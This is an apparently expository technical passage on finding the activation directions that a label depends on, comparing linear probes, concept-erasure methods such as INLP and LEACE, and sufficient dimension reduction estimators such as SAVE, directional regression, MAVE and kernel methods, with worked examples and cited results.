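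Replacing the yes/no label with a number doesn't always help either. If $Y = x_2^2$, the average of $x_2$ is zero for every value of $Y$, so slicing $Y$ more finely makes no difference. Portier and Delyon call this the SIR pathology, and it affects every method based on the mean of $X$ given $Y$.

### High accuracy with two directions missing

The probe scores poorly on labels B, C and D, so the researcher can at least tell that something is wrong. But a probe can also miss directions that a label depends on and lose no accuracy.

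For each activation, let Y be the sign of $x_1$ with probability 3/4 and the sign of $x_3x_4$ with probability 1/4, with the choice made at random and independently of X. The probability that Y is positive is then:

| | $x_3x_4 > 0$ | $x_3x_4 < 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 > 0$ | 1 | 3/4 |
| $x_1 < 0$ | 1/4 | 0 |

This probability depends on $x_1$, $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the structural dimension is 3.

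The most accurate classifier always picks the more probable value, which the table shows to be the sign of $x_1$ in all four cells. It is always right when $x_1$ and $x_3x_4$ have the same sign, and right three times in four when they don't. Each case occurs half the time, so its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = 87.5\%$$

A linear probe finds this classifier. The class means are ±0.598 along $x_1$ and zero along every other coordinate, so the probe puts all its weight on $x_1$. No classifier of these activations can be more accurate, not even a deep neural network with unlimited data. Yet the probe finds only one of the three relevant directions. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe's direction is sufficient, and neither does a nonlinear probe's failure to achieve higher accuracy.

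The missing directions do affect the probabilities. The probe is never wrong when $x_1$ and $x_3x_4$ agree in sign, and it is wrong a quarter of the time when they disagree. Someone who sees only $x_1$ can't tell these cases apart and has to give the probe's prediction a 7/8 probability of being correct in both. Y has 1 bit of uncertainty. $x_1$ removes 0.456 bits of it, and the three coordinates together remove 0.594, so about 23% of the available information lies outside the probe's direction.

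This gap can be detected by comparing cross-entropy, but not by comparing accuracy. However, a logistic probe fits an S-shaped curve to a probability that jumps from 1/8 to 7/8 at $x_1 = 0$, which raises its loss even if no direction is missing. Comparing a flexible function of the probe's score with a flexible function of the whole activation isolates the effect of the missing directions.

### Removing a direction and probing again

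One could try to find the missing directions by removing the probe's direction and training another probe on what remains. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP; Ravfogel et al., 2020) repeats this until a new probe performs no better than guessing. Its purpose is concept erasure, which means removing information about a label from activations.

INLP removes $x_1$ in the first round when applied to the label in the last example. The two classes then have equal means, so the second probe finds no direction to remove and the procedure stops. But $x_3$ and $x_4$ remain, and a nonlinear classifier can use them to predict the label with 62.5% accuracy.

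INLP can also remove too much. If Y is the sign of u, the first round removes u, but the correlated coordinate v still predicts Y with 80% accuracy. The second round then removes v, even though the central subspace contains only u. So the number of rounds does not estimate the structural dimension.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) removes the mean differences in a single step while changing the activations as little as possible on average. It whitens the activations, removes the directions along which the class means differ, and reverses the whitening. For a yes/no label, the formula reduces to

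$$r(x) = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where μ is the overall mean. The fraction is a score computed with the discriminant weights $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and LEACE subtracts a matching displacement along δ. In the example, it turns (u, v) into (0, v − 0.8u). The remainder is independent of u, so the label is gone, and the part of v that had nothing to do with u survives.

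In whitened coordinates, LEACE removes exactly the subspace that SIR finds when each class is a slice, so the same limit of H − 1 directions applies. In the *LEACE* experiments on BERT, a 2018 language model, the classes were 18 parts of speech, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and classifiers still did better afterwards than always guessing the most common class.

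Removing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 with INLP, but at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is easier to interpret, because INLP removes hundreds of dimensions, which could cause damage unrelated to parts of speech.

Mean differences can strongly affect a model's predictions. When the same researchers applied LEACE at every layer of the 2023 model LLaMA-7B, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69.

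### What survives linear erasure

LEACE removes no information about labels B, C and D because their class means are already equal. A nonlinear probe can therefore predict them as well after erasure as before.

A linear probe can recover such a label within part of the data. Among activations with positive $x_4$, label C is the sign of $x_3$, so a linear probe trained on that half can separate the classes perfectly. Likewise, if a layer represented only association and negation, a researcher who knew which statements contained "not" could recover truth by training one probe on those statements and another on the rest.

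*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies this problem in medical images. He, Li and colleagues wanted to share numerical representations of chest X-rays that would help diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the representations did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure appeared to have worked. But tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

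He and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If two yes/no labels are correlated, a representation can equalise the means for one label both overall and within each class of the other only if it loses all linear information about the other label. Their alternative equalises the means within each diagnosis and removes at most two directions, but the diagnosis itself can still reveal something about the tube.

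The LEACE guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit it. For new data, He and colleagues show that when the original mean difference is large, the squared length of the remaining difference scales with d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. For label A with 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 activations, the best linear probe could still reach roughly 70% accuracy on new activations after erasure, even if the covariance were known exactly.

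### Nonlinear erasure

Equalising the class means is only the first step towards removing a label completely. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the LEACE theorem to classifiers that are polynomials in the activation. A polynomial of degree N can't predict the label better than a constant if the average of every product of up to N coordinates is the same in every class. Under cross-entropy loss, the converse also holds.

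A classifier of degree 1 can predict label A. Labels B and C need degree 2, because they depend on $x_2^2$ and $x_3x_4$. Label D needs degree 3, because its classes have equal means and equal covariances and can be told apart only by the product $x_5x_6x_7$. Methods that compare covariances between classes can therefore find the directions of B and C but not those of D.

Quirke and Belrose's own method, QLEACE, equalises means and covariances, but it applies a different transformation to each class, which can introduce new differences between them. They tested it on images, whose pixel values fill a cube, and each transformation stretched the cube into a different shape. Two modern image classifiers learned slowly at first on the altered images, then improved abruptly after about 16 passes through the data and ended with a lower loss than on the originals. An eraser that applies the same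 transformation to all activations can't add information about the label in this way.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces Obliviator, a method that tries to remove every kind of dependence between the activation and the label at once. It trains an encoder to minimise the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the activation and smooth functions of the label. With a suitable choice of functions, the criterion is zero only if the two are independent. In tests on BERT, nonlinear classifiers predicted gender or race with about chance accuracy after Obliviator, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance.

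Some earlier methods mapped activations into nonlinear features and applied linear erasure there. Akbari and colleagues point out that this stops only classifiers that are linear in those features. *LEACE* had already reported that erasers built with one set of features generalised poorly to other sets.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) combines the linear and nonlinear approaches. Its fullest version first removes mean differences with LEACE, then the two leading directions of difference in covariance, and finally whatever a neural-network probe can still detect. The method retrains that probe from scratch every eight rounds, because a new probe can find information even after erasure has worked against the old one.

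In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an encoder to produce an output that is independent of the label but lets a decoder reconstruct the activation when given the label as well. In theory, if both goals are met perfectly, the output contains everything in the activation except the label. Training on finite data doesn't guarantee either goal. Their method reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from BERT activations to about 56%, roughly chance for that dataset, while classifiers could still predict profession with 74% accuracy. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was at most 61% at the same level of erasure.

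In principle, erasing a label need not remove much information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, an eraser can keep at most the information that remains uncertain about X once the label is known. For a balanced yes/no label that X determines, the minimum loss is therefore one bit. Replacing $x_3$ with its absolute value erases label C and loses exactly one bit, because the signs of $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent and the label depends on both.

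Finding such an eraser is much harder when nobody knows how the label is represented. *LEACE* conjectures that no efficient method can do this in general without damaging the activations. An activation could in theory contain a label in encrypted form, and standard assumptions in computer science imply that no practical probe could then read it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore describes its concept-removal results as improvements at a given level of linear leakage, not as guarantees of complete removal.

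Even a perfect eraser wouldn't necessarily identify the central subspace. Label C depends on both $x_3$ and $x_4$, but deleting $x_3$ alone erases it completely because $x_4$ by itself carries no information about the label. For label D, deleting any one of the three coordinates is enough. Erasing a label can therefore require deleting fewer directions than its structural dimension.

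## Methods that use differences in variance

A direction can matter to Y even if the mean activation along it is the same for every value of Y. Under label B, both classes have mean zero along $x_2$, but the variance of $x_2$ is about 1.86 in the positive class, where $x_2$ is far from zero, and 0.14 in the negative class.

Under label C, the sign of $x_3x_4$, both $x_3$ and $x_4$ have variance 1 in each class, and only their covariance changes. It is 2/π, or about 0.637, in the positive class, where the two coordinates share a sign, and about −0.637 in the negative class.

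### Sliced average variance estimation

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which Cook and Weisberg introduced in 1991, looks for such changes. It starts like SIR but compares covariances instead of means:

1. Whiten the activations and slice the data by Y, as in SIR.
2. In each slice, compute the covariance matrix $V_h$ of the whitened activations around the slice's own mean.
3. Form the matrix $M = \sum_h p_h (I - V_h)^2$, where $p_h$ is the slice's share of the data.
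4. Take the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues, and convert them back to the original coordinates, as in SIR.

With unlimited data and fine slices, M becomes

$$M_{\text{SAVE}} = E\big[(I - \mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y))^2\big]$$

where Z is the whitened activation. Its overall covariance is the identity I, so the difference in brackets is zero along any direction that Y leaves alone.

Without the square, differences of opposite sign can cancel. Under label B, the difference along $x_2$ is −0.86 in one class and 0.86 in the other, so the plain average is zero, while the average square is 0.735. SAVE counts unusually large variances as well as unusually small ones. *Linear Contour Learning* (2014), a paper on a related method, includes a warning that SAVE picks the wrong direction when a slice consists of two short strips far apart, but this would be true of a method that looked only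 for small variances, not of SAVE.

For label C, the calculation in the plane of $x_3$ and $x_4$ is

$$(I - V_\pm)^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \mp 2/\pi \\ \mp 2/\pi & 0 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \frac{4}{\pi^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both directions therefore get the eigenvalue 4/π², or 0.405.

| Label | What differs between the classes | Nonzero SAVE eigenvalues | Directions needed |
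|---|---|---|---|
| A | mean of $x_1$ | 0.405 | 1 |
| B | variance of $x_2$ | 0.735 | 1 |
| C | covariance of $x_3$ and $x_4$ | 0.405, 0.405 | 2 |
| D | neither means nor covariances | none | 3 |

SAVE finds label A's direction even though $x_1$ has the same variance in both classes, because that variance is 0.363, compared with 1 overall. The overall variance is larger because it includes the gap between the class means.

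With two classes, SAVE can find any number of directions, whereas SIR can find only one. In the earlier example, Y follows the sign of $x_1$ three times in four and the sign of $x_3x_4$ otherwise, and the linear probe found only $x_1$. SAVE also finds $x_3$ and $x_4$, but their signal is weak, with eigenvalues of 0.025 each compared with 0.128 for $x_1$.

### The constant-variance condition

SAVE needs the linearity condition and one more: the covariance of X given its projection onto the central subspace must be the same wherever the projection falls. Let P project whitened activations onto the central subspace, and let Q = I − P. Under both conditions, Z has mean PZ and covariance Q once PZ is known. Y adds nothing to this, so

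$$I - \mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y) = P\,\big(I - \mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y)\big)\,P$$

and every direction that SAVE finds lies in the central subspace.

Portier and Delyon prove that, among whitened activations whose distribution is unchanged by rotation, only Gaussian ones satisfy the condition. Suppose instead that each activation is a Gaussian vector times a random number whose square is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and that Y records whether $x_2^2$ exceeds its median. Activations with $x_2^2$ above the median tend to have the larger multiplier, so their variance in every other direction is about 1.12, compared with 0.88 for the rest. SAVE then gives $x_2$ an eigenvalue of 0.78, but it also gives each of the 4,095 irrelevant directions an eigenvalue of 0.013.

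The right direction still ranks first here because the irrelevant directions all share one eigenvalue. Portier and Delyon use this fact in a method that identifies eigenvalues different from the shared one. The method allows the leftover variance to change with the projection, as long as it changes equally in all irrelevant directions.

Li and Wang (2007) defend the two conditions in *On Directional Regression for Dimension Reduction*. They cite results showing that most low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data are close to Gaussian, so both conditions should hold approximately when d is large. But those results concern randomly chosen directions, and the directions behind a behaviour need not be typical. Increasing d also does not remove the effect of a shared random multiplier.

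SAVE can still be useful when the conditions fail. In the earlier example with an extra coordinate $t = x_3x_4 + \text{noise}$, a linear probe for label C found only $t$. SAVE gives $x_3$ and $x_4$ eigenvalues of 0.405 each and $t$ an eigenvalue of 0.16, so it recovers the right plane plus one direction that isn't needed to predict the label.

### Principal Hessian directions

Principal Hessian directions (pHd), which Ker-Chau Li proposed in 1992, needs only one matrix for the whole dataset:

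$$H = E\big[(Y - E(Y))\,ZZ^\top\big]$$

If X is Gaussian, H equals the average Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of the mean of Y given Z, so pHd finds directions along which that mean curves. For $Y = x_2^2$, the second derivative along $x_2$ is 2 everywhere, so pHd finds the direction that SIR misses. It does this without estimating a covariance in every slice.

For a balanced yes/no label coded as 1 and 0, H is a quarter of the difference between the two classes' averages of $ZZ^\top$. Label B gives an eigenvalue of 0.43, and label C gives 0.318 and −0.318. The eigenvalues need to be ranked by absolute value, because ranking them by signed value puts C's second direction last. Ghojogh and colleagues tell readers to take the largest eigenvalues but don't mention absolute value.

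Labels A and D give H = 0. More generally, pHd misses straight-line trends and any direction that affects only the spread of Y, so it can't replace SIR, though it complements it.

### Contour regression

Slicing ignores comparisons between activations in different slices, even when their Y values are nearly equal. Li, Zha and Chiaromonte (2005), in *Contour Regression*, use pairs of activations to avoid this loss. Their simple version keeps every pair whose Y values differ by at most c and averages the products of the differences:

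$$K = E\big[(\tilde Z - Z)(\tilde Z - Z)^\top \,\big|\, |\tilde Y - Y| \le c\big]$$

Here $(\tilde Z, \tilde Y)$ is a second, independent draw. Along an irrelevant direction, the average squared difference is 2, the same as for arbitrary pairs. Along a relevant direction it should be smaller, because similar outcomes usually require similar values there. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues therefore estimate the central subspace.

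Li and colleagues compared simple contour regression with SAVE, SIR and pHd on $Y = x_1^2 + x_2 + \text{noise}$, with four coordinates and 100 samples. SIR misses $x_1$ in this model, and pHd misses $x_2$. At the middle noise level, the average error was 0.25 for simple contour regression, 0.54 for SAVE and 0.79 for both SIR and pHd, where 0 means the estimated plane is correct.

The advantage disappears for a balanced yes/no label. If c is below 1, the method keeps only pairs from the same class, and K is twice the average covariance within classes, or $2(I - M_{\text{SIR}})$. The method therefore finds the same directions as SIR. Under label B, for instance, the average squared difference along $x_2$ is 3.71 in one class and 0.29 in the other. The average of the two is 2, the same as for an irrelevant direction.

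General contour regression uses a stricter test for each pair. It draws a line through the two activations, estimates the variance of Y among all samples in a tube around that line, and keeps the pair if the variance is small. This rejects pairs that have equal Y values even though Y varies between them. However, the variance can only be estimated if the tube contains other samples. In the 4,096-dimensional test data, nearly every other activation lies about 78 units from such a line, while the two activations that define it are about 91 units apart. A tube therefore contains either almost none of the other activations or almost all of them.

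### Directional regression

SAVE needs many more activations than SIR to detect a small shift in the mean. Suppose two balanced classes have means of 0.1 and −0.1 along a whitened direction. SIR uses the shift of 0.1 directly, and the standard error of a mean falls to 0.1 with 100 activations. SAVE relies on the resulting 1% drop in the variance within classes, and the standard error of a variance doesn't fall to 0.01 until there are about 20,000 activations.

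Li and Wang's directional regression combines both kinds of evidence. It also averages over pairs, but it keeps pairs from different slices:

$$A(Y, \tilde Y) = E\big[(Z - \tilde Z)(Z - \tilde Z)^\top \,\big|\, Y, \tilde Y\big], \qquad M_{\text{DR}} = E\big[(2I - A(Y,\tilde Y))^2\big]$$

Under label A, the average squared difference along $x_1$ is 0.73 for pairs from the same class and 3.27 for pairs from different classes, instead of 2. Both deviations from 2 contribute to the eigenvalue, which is 1.62, four times SAVE's. For labels B and C, the eigenvalues are only twice SAVE's. Directional regression therefore gives a shift in the mean twice as much weight, relative to a change in covariance, as SAVE does.

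The matrix can be computed from the means and second moments of the slices, without listing pairs. With 2,000 samples of 20 variables, this took Li and Wang 0.15 seconds on a laptop of the time. Simple contour regression took 24 seconds, and general contour regression took 76 minutes.

They also compared the methods' accuracy in simulations with 500 samples, 20 variables and two relevant directions. They measured error on a scale from 0 for the correct plane to 4 for a perpendicular one. When Y depended on the square of one projection and almost linearly on the other, the average error was 1.74 for SIR, 1.05 for SAVE and 0.25 for directional regression. When both trends were close to linear, directional regression was only slightly more accurate than SIR, with an average error of 1.52 compared with 1.54.

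Li and Wang compared the methods on 780 handwritten zeros and 719 handwritten nines, each described by 16 numbers. SIR's single direction separated the two digits by their means. SAVE found directions along which the digits differed in spread, but it failed to separate their means. The first three directions from directional regression captured both differences.

### When an estimator is exhaustive

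An estimator is exhaustive if, given unlimited data, it recovers the whole central subspace and not just part of it. Ghojogh and colleagues list SAVE as exhaustive without qualification, but Li and Wang's theorem has conditions. Besides linearity and constant variance, it requires the following for every nonzero direction v in the central subspace of Z:

$$E(v^\top Z \mid Y) \quad \text{or} \quad E\big((v^\top Z)^2 \mid Y\big) \quad \text{varies with } Y$$

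Directional regression is exhaustive if at least one of the two varies. Li and Wang also prove that SAVE and directional regression always span the same subspace in the limit of unlimited data, so SAVE is exhaustive under the same condition.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Under label C, $x_3$ violates it because $x_3$ has mean 0 and mean square 1 in both classes, but SAVE still finds $x_3$ through its covariance with $x_4$. SAVE misses a direction v in the central subspace only if $\mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y)\,v = v$ for every value of Y, which means that v's variance and its covariances with all other directions do not change with Y.

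Label D, the sign of $x_5x_6x_7$, violates even this weaker requirement. Each of the three coordinates has mean 0 and variance 1 in both classes. Every pair has covariance 0 in both classes, because the third coordinate is equally likely to make the label positive or negative, whatever the signs of the other two. Any weighted sum of the three therefore has the same mean and variance in both classes, so no direction in the central subspace meets Li and Wang's condition, and $M_{\text{SAVE}}$ and $M_{\text{DR}}$ are both zero. The lowest-order moment that differs between the classes is the mean of $x_5x_6x_7$, which is 0.508 in one and −0.508 in the other.

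Li and Wang consider their condition mild, since one would expect the mean or spread of X along a direction that matters to Y to change with Y. This expectation fails for three directions with label D. An older result guarantees that SAVE is exhaustive if X is normal within each class, because means and covariances then describe the classes completely. Li and colleagues call that assumption very restrictive, and label D's classes are far from normal.

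Cook and Forzani (2008), in *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, assume each class is normally distributed and choose the subspace with the highest likelihood. In their simulations this was often much more accurate than SAVE or directional regression. But it uses the same two moments, so it doesn't help with label D, where all subspaces have the same likelihood in the limit. They note that surfaces that rise and fall repeatedly may require higher moments.

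A more detailed outcome sometimes solves the problem. If the researcher has the numerical score $x_5x_6x_7$ and not just its sign, SAVE can find all three directions. When the product is large in absolute value, each coordinate tends to be too, so each coordinate's variance differs between slices. Slicing the score only at zero would lose this information.

### The cost of estimating covariances

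For the test data, SAVE needs a separate 4,096 × 4,096 covariance matrix for each class. A modern computer handles matrices of this size easily, but getting enough activations to estimate them is harder.

With 1,000 activations per class, each class's sample covariance has rank at most 999 and so has zero variance in at least 3,097 dimensions. In SAVE, this counts as a deviation of 1 from the identity, which is larger than the true deviation of 0.637 under label C. The overall covariance, estimated from 2,000 activations, is also singular, so the activations cannot be whitened without some adjustment.

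SAVE can still fail when there are more activations than dimensions. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* (2007) derives an error term proportional to 1/c, where c is the number of points per slice. For whitened Gaussian data with a known overall covariance, this term adds about d/c to the SAVE matrix in every direction. With 5,000 activations per class, that is 0.82, twice the eigenvalue that SAVE should detect under label C. Random variation around this amount can hide the real signal, although adding the same amount in every direction would leave the eigenvectors unchanged. For this reason, *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* repeats Cook's advice to try both SIR and SAVE.

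Olorede and Yahya (2019), in *A New Covariance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, review several remedies for small samples, including shrinkage, which pulls an unstable covariance matrix towards a simpler one. If the target is the average covariance of all classes, shrinkage removes part of the difference that SAVE measures. Under label C, shrinking halfway to the average cuts the covariances from ±0.637 to ±0.318 and the SAVE eigenvalue from 0.405 to 0.101. Olorede and Yahya call the general problem a loss of covariance information, and their own estimator still mixes in the pooled covariance.

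Another form of shrinkage adds λ to every variance before whitening. A direction with variance λ then has whitened variance 0.5, even if it has nothing to do with Y. SAVE would count an irrelevant direction like this as relevant unless the analyst replaces I with the overall covariance of the whitened data. Relevant directions with variance far below λ have almost no variance after whitening.

Sparse methods assume that only a few coordinates of X matter. *A unified generalization of inverse regression via adaptive column selection* (2024) compares several sparse versions of SIR and SAVE. The sparsity assumption suits gene data, where each coordinate is one gene. It fits the test labels only because their directions lie on the axes. A random rotation would spread each direction over many coordinates, and a sparse estimate would have to drop most of it.

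The third remedy is to project the activations onto their leading principal components, the directions of greatest variance, and apply SAVE there. Olorede and Yahya object that this step ignores Y. The projection can discard a relevant direction that has little variance, and the loss can extend beyond that direction. If the projection removes $x_4$ and keeps $x_3$, nothing in the remaining data predicts label C, and SAVE would find no relevant direction even with unlimited data.

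## Nonparametric estimation with kernels and gradients

SIR and SAVE use the distribution of activations at each value of Y. One can instead model the mean of Y as a function of the activation and find the directions along which the mean changes. This approach needs neither the linearity condition nor the constant-variance condition, and it can find all three directions of label D, which SAVE misses. However, it requires estimating an unknown function of 4,096 variables, which is difficult.

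### Why gradients span the central mean subspace

Let m(x) be the mean of Y given the activation x, and let the columns of β span the central mean subspace. Then m(x) = g(β⊤x) for some function g. If g is differentiable, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla m(x) = \beta\,\nabla g(\beta^\top x)$$

The gradient at every point is therefore a combination of the columns of β. Averaging its outer products over the data gives

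$$M = E\big[\nabla m(X)\,\nabla m(X)^\top\big] = \beta\,E\big[\nabla g\,\nabla g^\top\big]\,\beta^\top$$

so every eigenvector of M with a nonzero eigenvalue lies in the central mean subspace. These eigenvectors span the whole subspace if the matrix in the middle has full rank. As *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* explains, this requires that β has no redundant columns and that the gradients come from a region where m varies in every relevant direction.

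Taking the outer product keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling in the average. For $Y = x_2^2$, the gradient along $x_2$ is $2x_2$, which averages to zero, but its square averages to 4. For $Y = x_5x_6x_7$, the gradient is $(x_6x_7,\ x_5x_7,\ x_5x_6)$, and M has an eigenvalue of 1 for each of the three directions.

The mean of our yes/no labels jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful gradient, so we first smooth it by adding a little Gaussian noise to the activations, as before. M then has three equal nonzero eigenvalues for label D. For the label that follows the sign of $x_1$ three times in four and the sign of $x_3x_4$ otherwise, M recovers all three directions. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the eigenvalue for $x_1$ is about ten times those for $x_3$ and $x_4$.

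Gradient-based estimation has trouble with clustered activations. If the data fill two separate squares and Y indicates which square a point is in, m is constant within each square, so its gradient is zero at every data point, even though a linear probe would separate the squares perfectly. A fitted function has to rise somewhere in the gap between the squares, where its gradient depends on the fitting method as well as the data.

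The order of the eigenvalues also depends on the units. Dividing one coordinate by 100 multiplies the gradient along it by 100 and its contribution to M by 10,000. This doesn't affect the span of M, but it can change which directions an analyst keeps. Whitening puts all directions on the same scale.

If Y is computed from the model's own output, backpropagation gives exact gradients. For an outside label, one has to estimate m first.

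### Local linear fits

The outer product of gradients method (OPG), which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2002, estimates the gradient separately at each activation $X_j$. It fits a flat surface to the nearby data by minimising

$$\sum_i w_{ij}\,\big(Y_i - a_j - b_j^\top(X_i - X_j)\big)^2$$

where the weight $w_{ij}$ is large if $X_i$ is close to $X_j$. The slope $b_j$ estimates the gradient, and the leading eigenvectors of the average of $b_jb_j^\top$ estimate the subspace.

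Minimum average variance estimation (MAVE), from the same paper, requires all the slopes to lie in one k-dimensional subspace. It minimises the total squared error over that subspace and the local fits together, and it measures closeness within the subspace. With unlimited data, it minimises

$$E\big[(Y - E(Y \mid V^\top X))^2\big]$$

over matrices V with k columns. The minimum is the variance of the noise in Y, and V reaches it only if $V^\top X$ determines the mean of Y. If k is the dimension of the central mean subspace, the columns of V must therefore span it.

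Both methods assume that X has a density and that m is smooth. To find the central subspace of a numerical Y, one can apply OPG to several functions of Y, such as whether it exceeds various thresholds, and add up the resulting matrices.

Local fits need nearby activations, but in high dimensions even the nearest ones are far away. Among 10,000 of our Gaussian activations, a given activation is typically about 91 units from another and about 87 from its nearest neighbour. A local slope also has 4,096 entries, so estimating it without further assumptions takes at least 4,097 activations in each neighbourhood.

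An adaptive version of OPG reduces this problem by measuring closeness mainly along the directions found so far, then estimating the gradients again in narrower neighbourhoods. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* proves that the method's final error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if the structural dimension is at most 3, however many coordinates X has. The theorem holds d fixed as n grows and assumes that the structural dimension is known. The first round still estimates gradients in all d dimensions, with a neighbourhood width proportional to $(\ln n/n)^{1/(6+d)}$. For d = 4,096 and a million activations, this expression is 0.997, so the neighbourhoods have barely shrunk. The paper's simulations used at most 20 coordinates.

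MAVE also has trouble with nearly constant combinations of coordinates. Kapla, Fertl and Bura (2021), in *Fusing Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Neural Networks*, applied it to 21,613 house sales whose variables included total living area and the two areas that add up to it, above ground and basement. MAVE gave the three areas weights of 0.577, −0.577 and −0.577, which cancel for every house, and its single direction explained less than 2% of the variance in price. A neural network restricted to one direction explained about half. Kapla and colleagues suspect a numerical fault in the MAVE software. Activations whose coordinates sum to zero after normalisation have the same kind of linear constraint.

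### Comparing candidate subspaces

Kernel dimension reduction (KDR) replaces local fits with a global measure of what a projection leaves unexplained. Fukumizu, Bach and Jordan (2009), in *Kernel dimension reduction in regression*, start from the formula for residual covariance in linear regression:

$$\Sigma_{YY|U} = \Sigma_{YY} - \Sigma_{YU}\,\Sigma_{UU}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{UY}$$

Here U is the projected activation $V^\top X$. In KDR, these symbols stand for covariances between nonlinear functions of Y and of U. Kernels, which measure the similarity of two points, define these functions. The resulting conditional covariance operator describes how much functions of Y still vary once U is known. If the kernels are rich enough, as Gaussian kernels are, this operator is smallest exactly when U is sufficient. KDR therefore targets the whole central subspace, not just the directions that affect the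 mean of Y.

With n activations, KDR minimises

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[G_Y\,(G_U + n\varepsilon I)^{-1}\big]$$

over V, where $G_Y$ and $G_U$ are centred n × n matrices of similarities. The small number ε makes the second matrix invertible, as Ghojogh and colleagues note. Fukumizu and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the central subspace under weak conditions, without assuming linearity. But the objective can have many local minima, and each evaluation involves an n × n matrix, which has 100 million entries for 10,000 activations.

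*Gradient-based kernel dimension reduction for supervised learning* (2011) avoids the search. It uses the same kernel machinery to estimate the mean of functions of Y given X, differentiates the estimate, averages the outer products of the gradients, and takes eigenvectors of the result. For a yes/no label, this amounts to fitting a kernel regression and computing its average gradient outer product (AGOP), which is also the first round of the recursive feature machine described below.

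Conditional variance estimation (CVE), from *Conditional Variance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2021), looks for the directions to discard. For each activation x, it takes the activations that differ from x mainly along a candidate set of directions and computes the variance of Y among them. If all the candidate directions are irrelevant, the mean of Y is the same throughout this group, so the variance comes only from noise. CVE chooses the candidate set that minimises the average of these variances and returns the subspace perpendicular to it.

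Fertl and Bura extend CVE to the central subspace by averaging its objective over several functions of Y. They prove that the estimate is consistent if the functions are bounded, the number of directions is known, and X has a smooth density on a bounded convex set. In one simulation, Y had mean $x_2$ and a noise level that depended on $x_1$. CVE on Y itself targets only $x_2$, but the extended version recovered both directions with threshold functions or with sines and cosines of Y. With powers of Y, which are unbounded, the error didn't fall as the sample grew from 100 to 1,000.

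CVE groups activations by their distance in the k directions it keeps, so it doesn't need close neighbours in all d dimensions. The search is difficult because the matrix of discarded directions has nearly 17 million entries when k = 2 and d = 4,096. Even with 20 coordinates, CVE took so long on 2,048 samples that Kapla and colleagues left out those results.

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they wanted to know which features of natural images or sounds make a neuron fire. Natural stimuli are far from Gaussian, so methods that assume symmetry can give the wrong features. In 2004, Sharpee, Rust and Bialek proposed maximally informative dimensions, the directions that maximise the mutual information

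$$I(Y; V^\top X) = E\left[\log_2 \frac{P(Y \mid V^\top X)}{P(Y)}\right]$$

where X is the stimulus and Y records whether the neuron fires. A projection can't carry more information about Y than X does, and it carries as much only if it is sufficient. Maximising the information is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy of the best predictor that sees only the projection.

For label C, the sign of $x_3x_4$, the line along $x_3$ carries no information, the diagonal $x_3 + x_4$ carries 0.279 bits, and the plane of $x_3$ and $x_4$ carries the full 1 bit. A search for a single direction would therefore return a diagonal, and it would need a second direction to complete the plane. The information is usually estimated by sorting the projections into bins. With 15 bins per direction, three directions need 3,375 bins, and sparsely filled bins inflate the estimate.

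### Neural networks with a narrow first layer

A neural network can replace the local fits. Kapla and colleagues first train an ordinary network to predict Y and compute its AGOP. They then build a second network whose first layer reduces the input to k numbers, using the AGOP's k leading eigenvectors as that layer's starting weights. Training adjusts this layer and the rest of the network together. The second stage was very sensitive to its starting point. Kapla and colleagues could not prove that the method is consistent, because this would require proving that the trained networks converge to the true function.

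In their largest simulation, Y was the sum of three squared coordinates plus noise. They increased the sample size n and the number of coordinates d together. The error ranges from 0, when the estimated subspace is exact, to 1.

| n | d | MAVE error | MAVE time | Network error | Network time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.063 | 5 seconds | 0.055 | 49 seconds |
| 4,000 | 63 | 0.045 | 71 seconds | 0.050 | 91 seconds |
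| 16,000 | 126 | 0.032 | 24 minutes | 0.063 | 4 minutes |
| 64,000 | 253 | 0.023 | 12 hours | 0.095 | 9 minutes |
| 256,000 | 506 | not run | not run | 0.153 | 28 minutes |

MAVE became more accurate but far too slow. The network stayed fast, but its error nearly tripled. Shorter training may explain part of the higher error, since Kapla and colleagues halved the number of passes through the data at each step.

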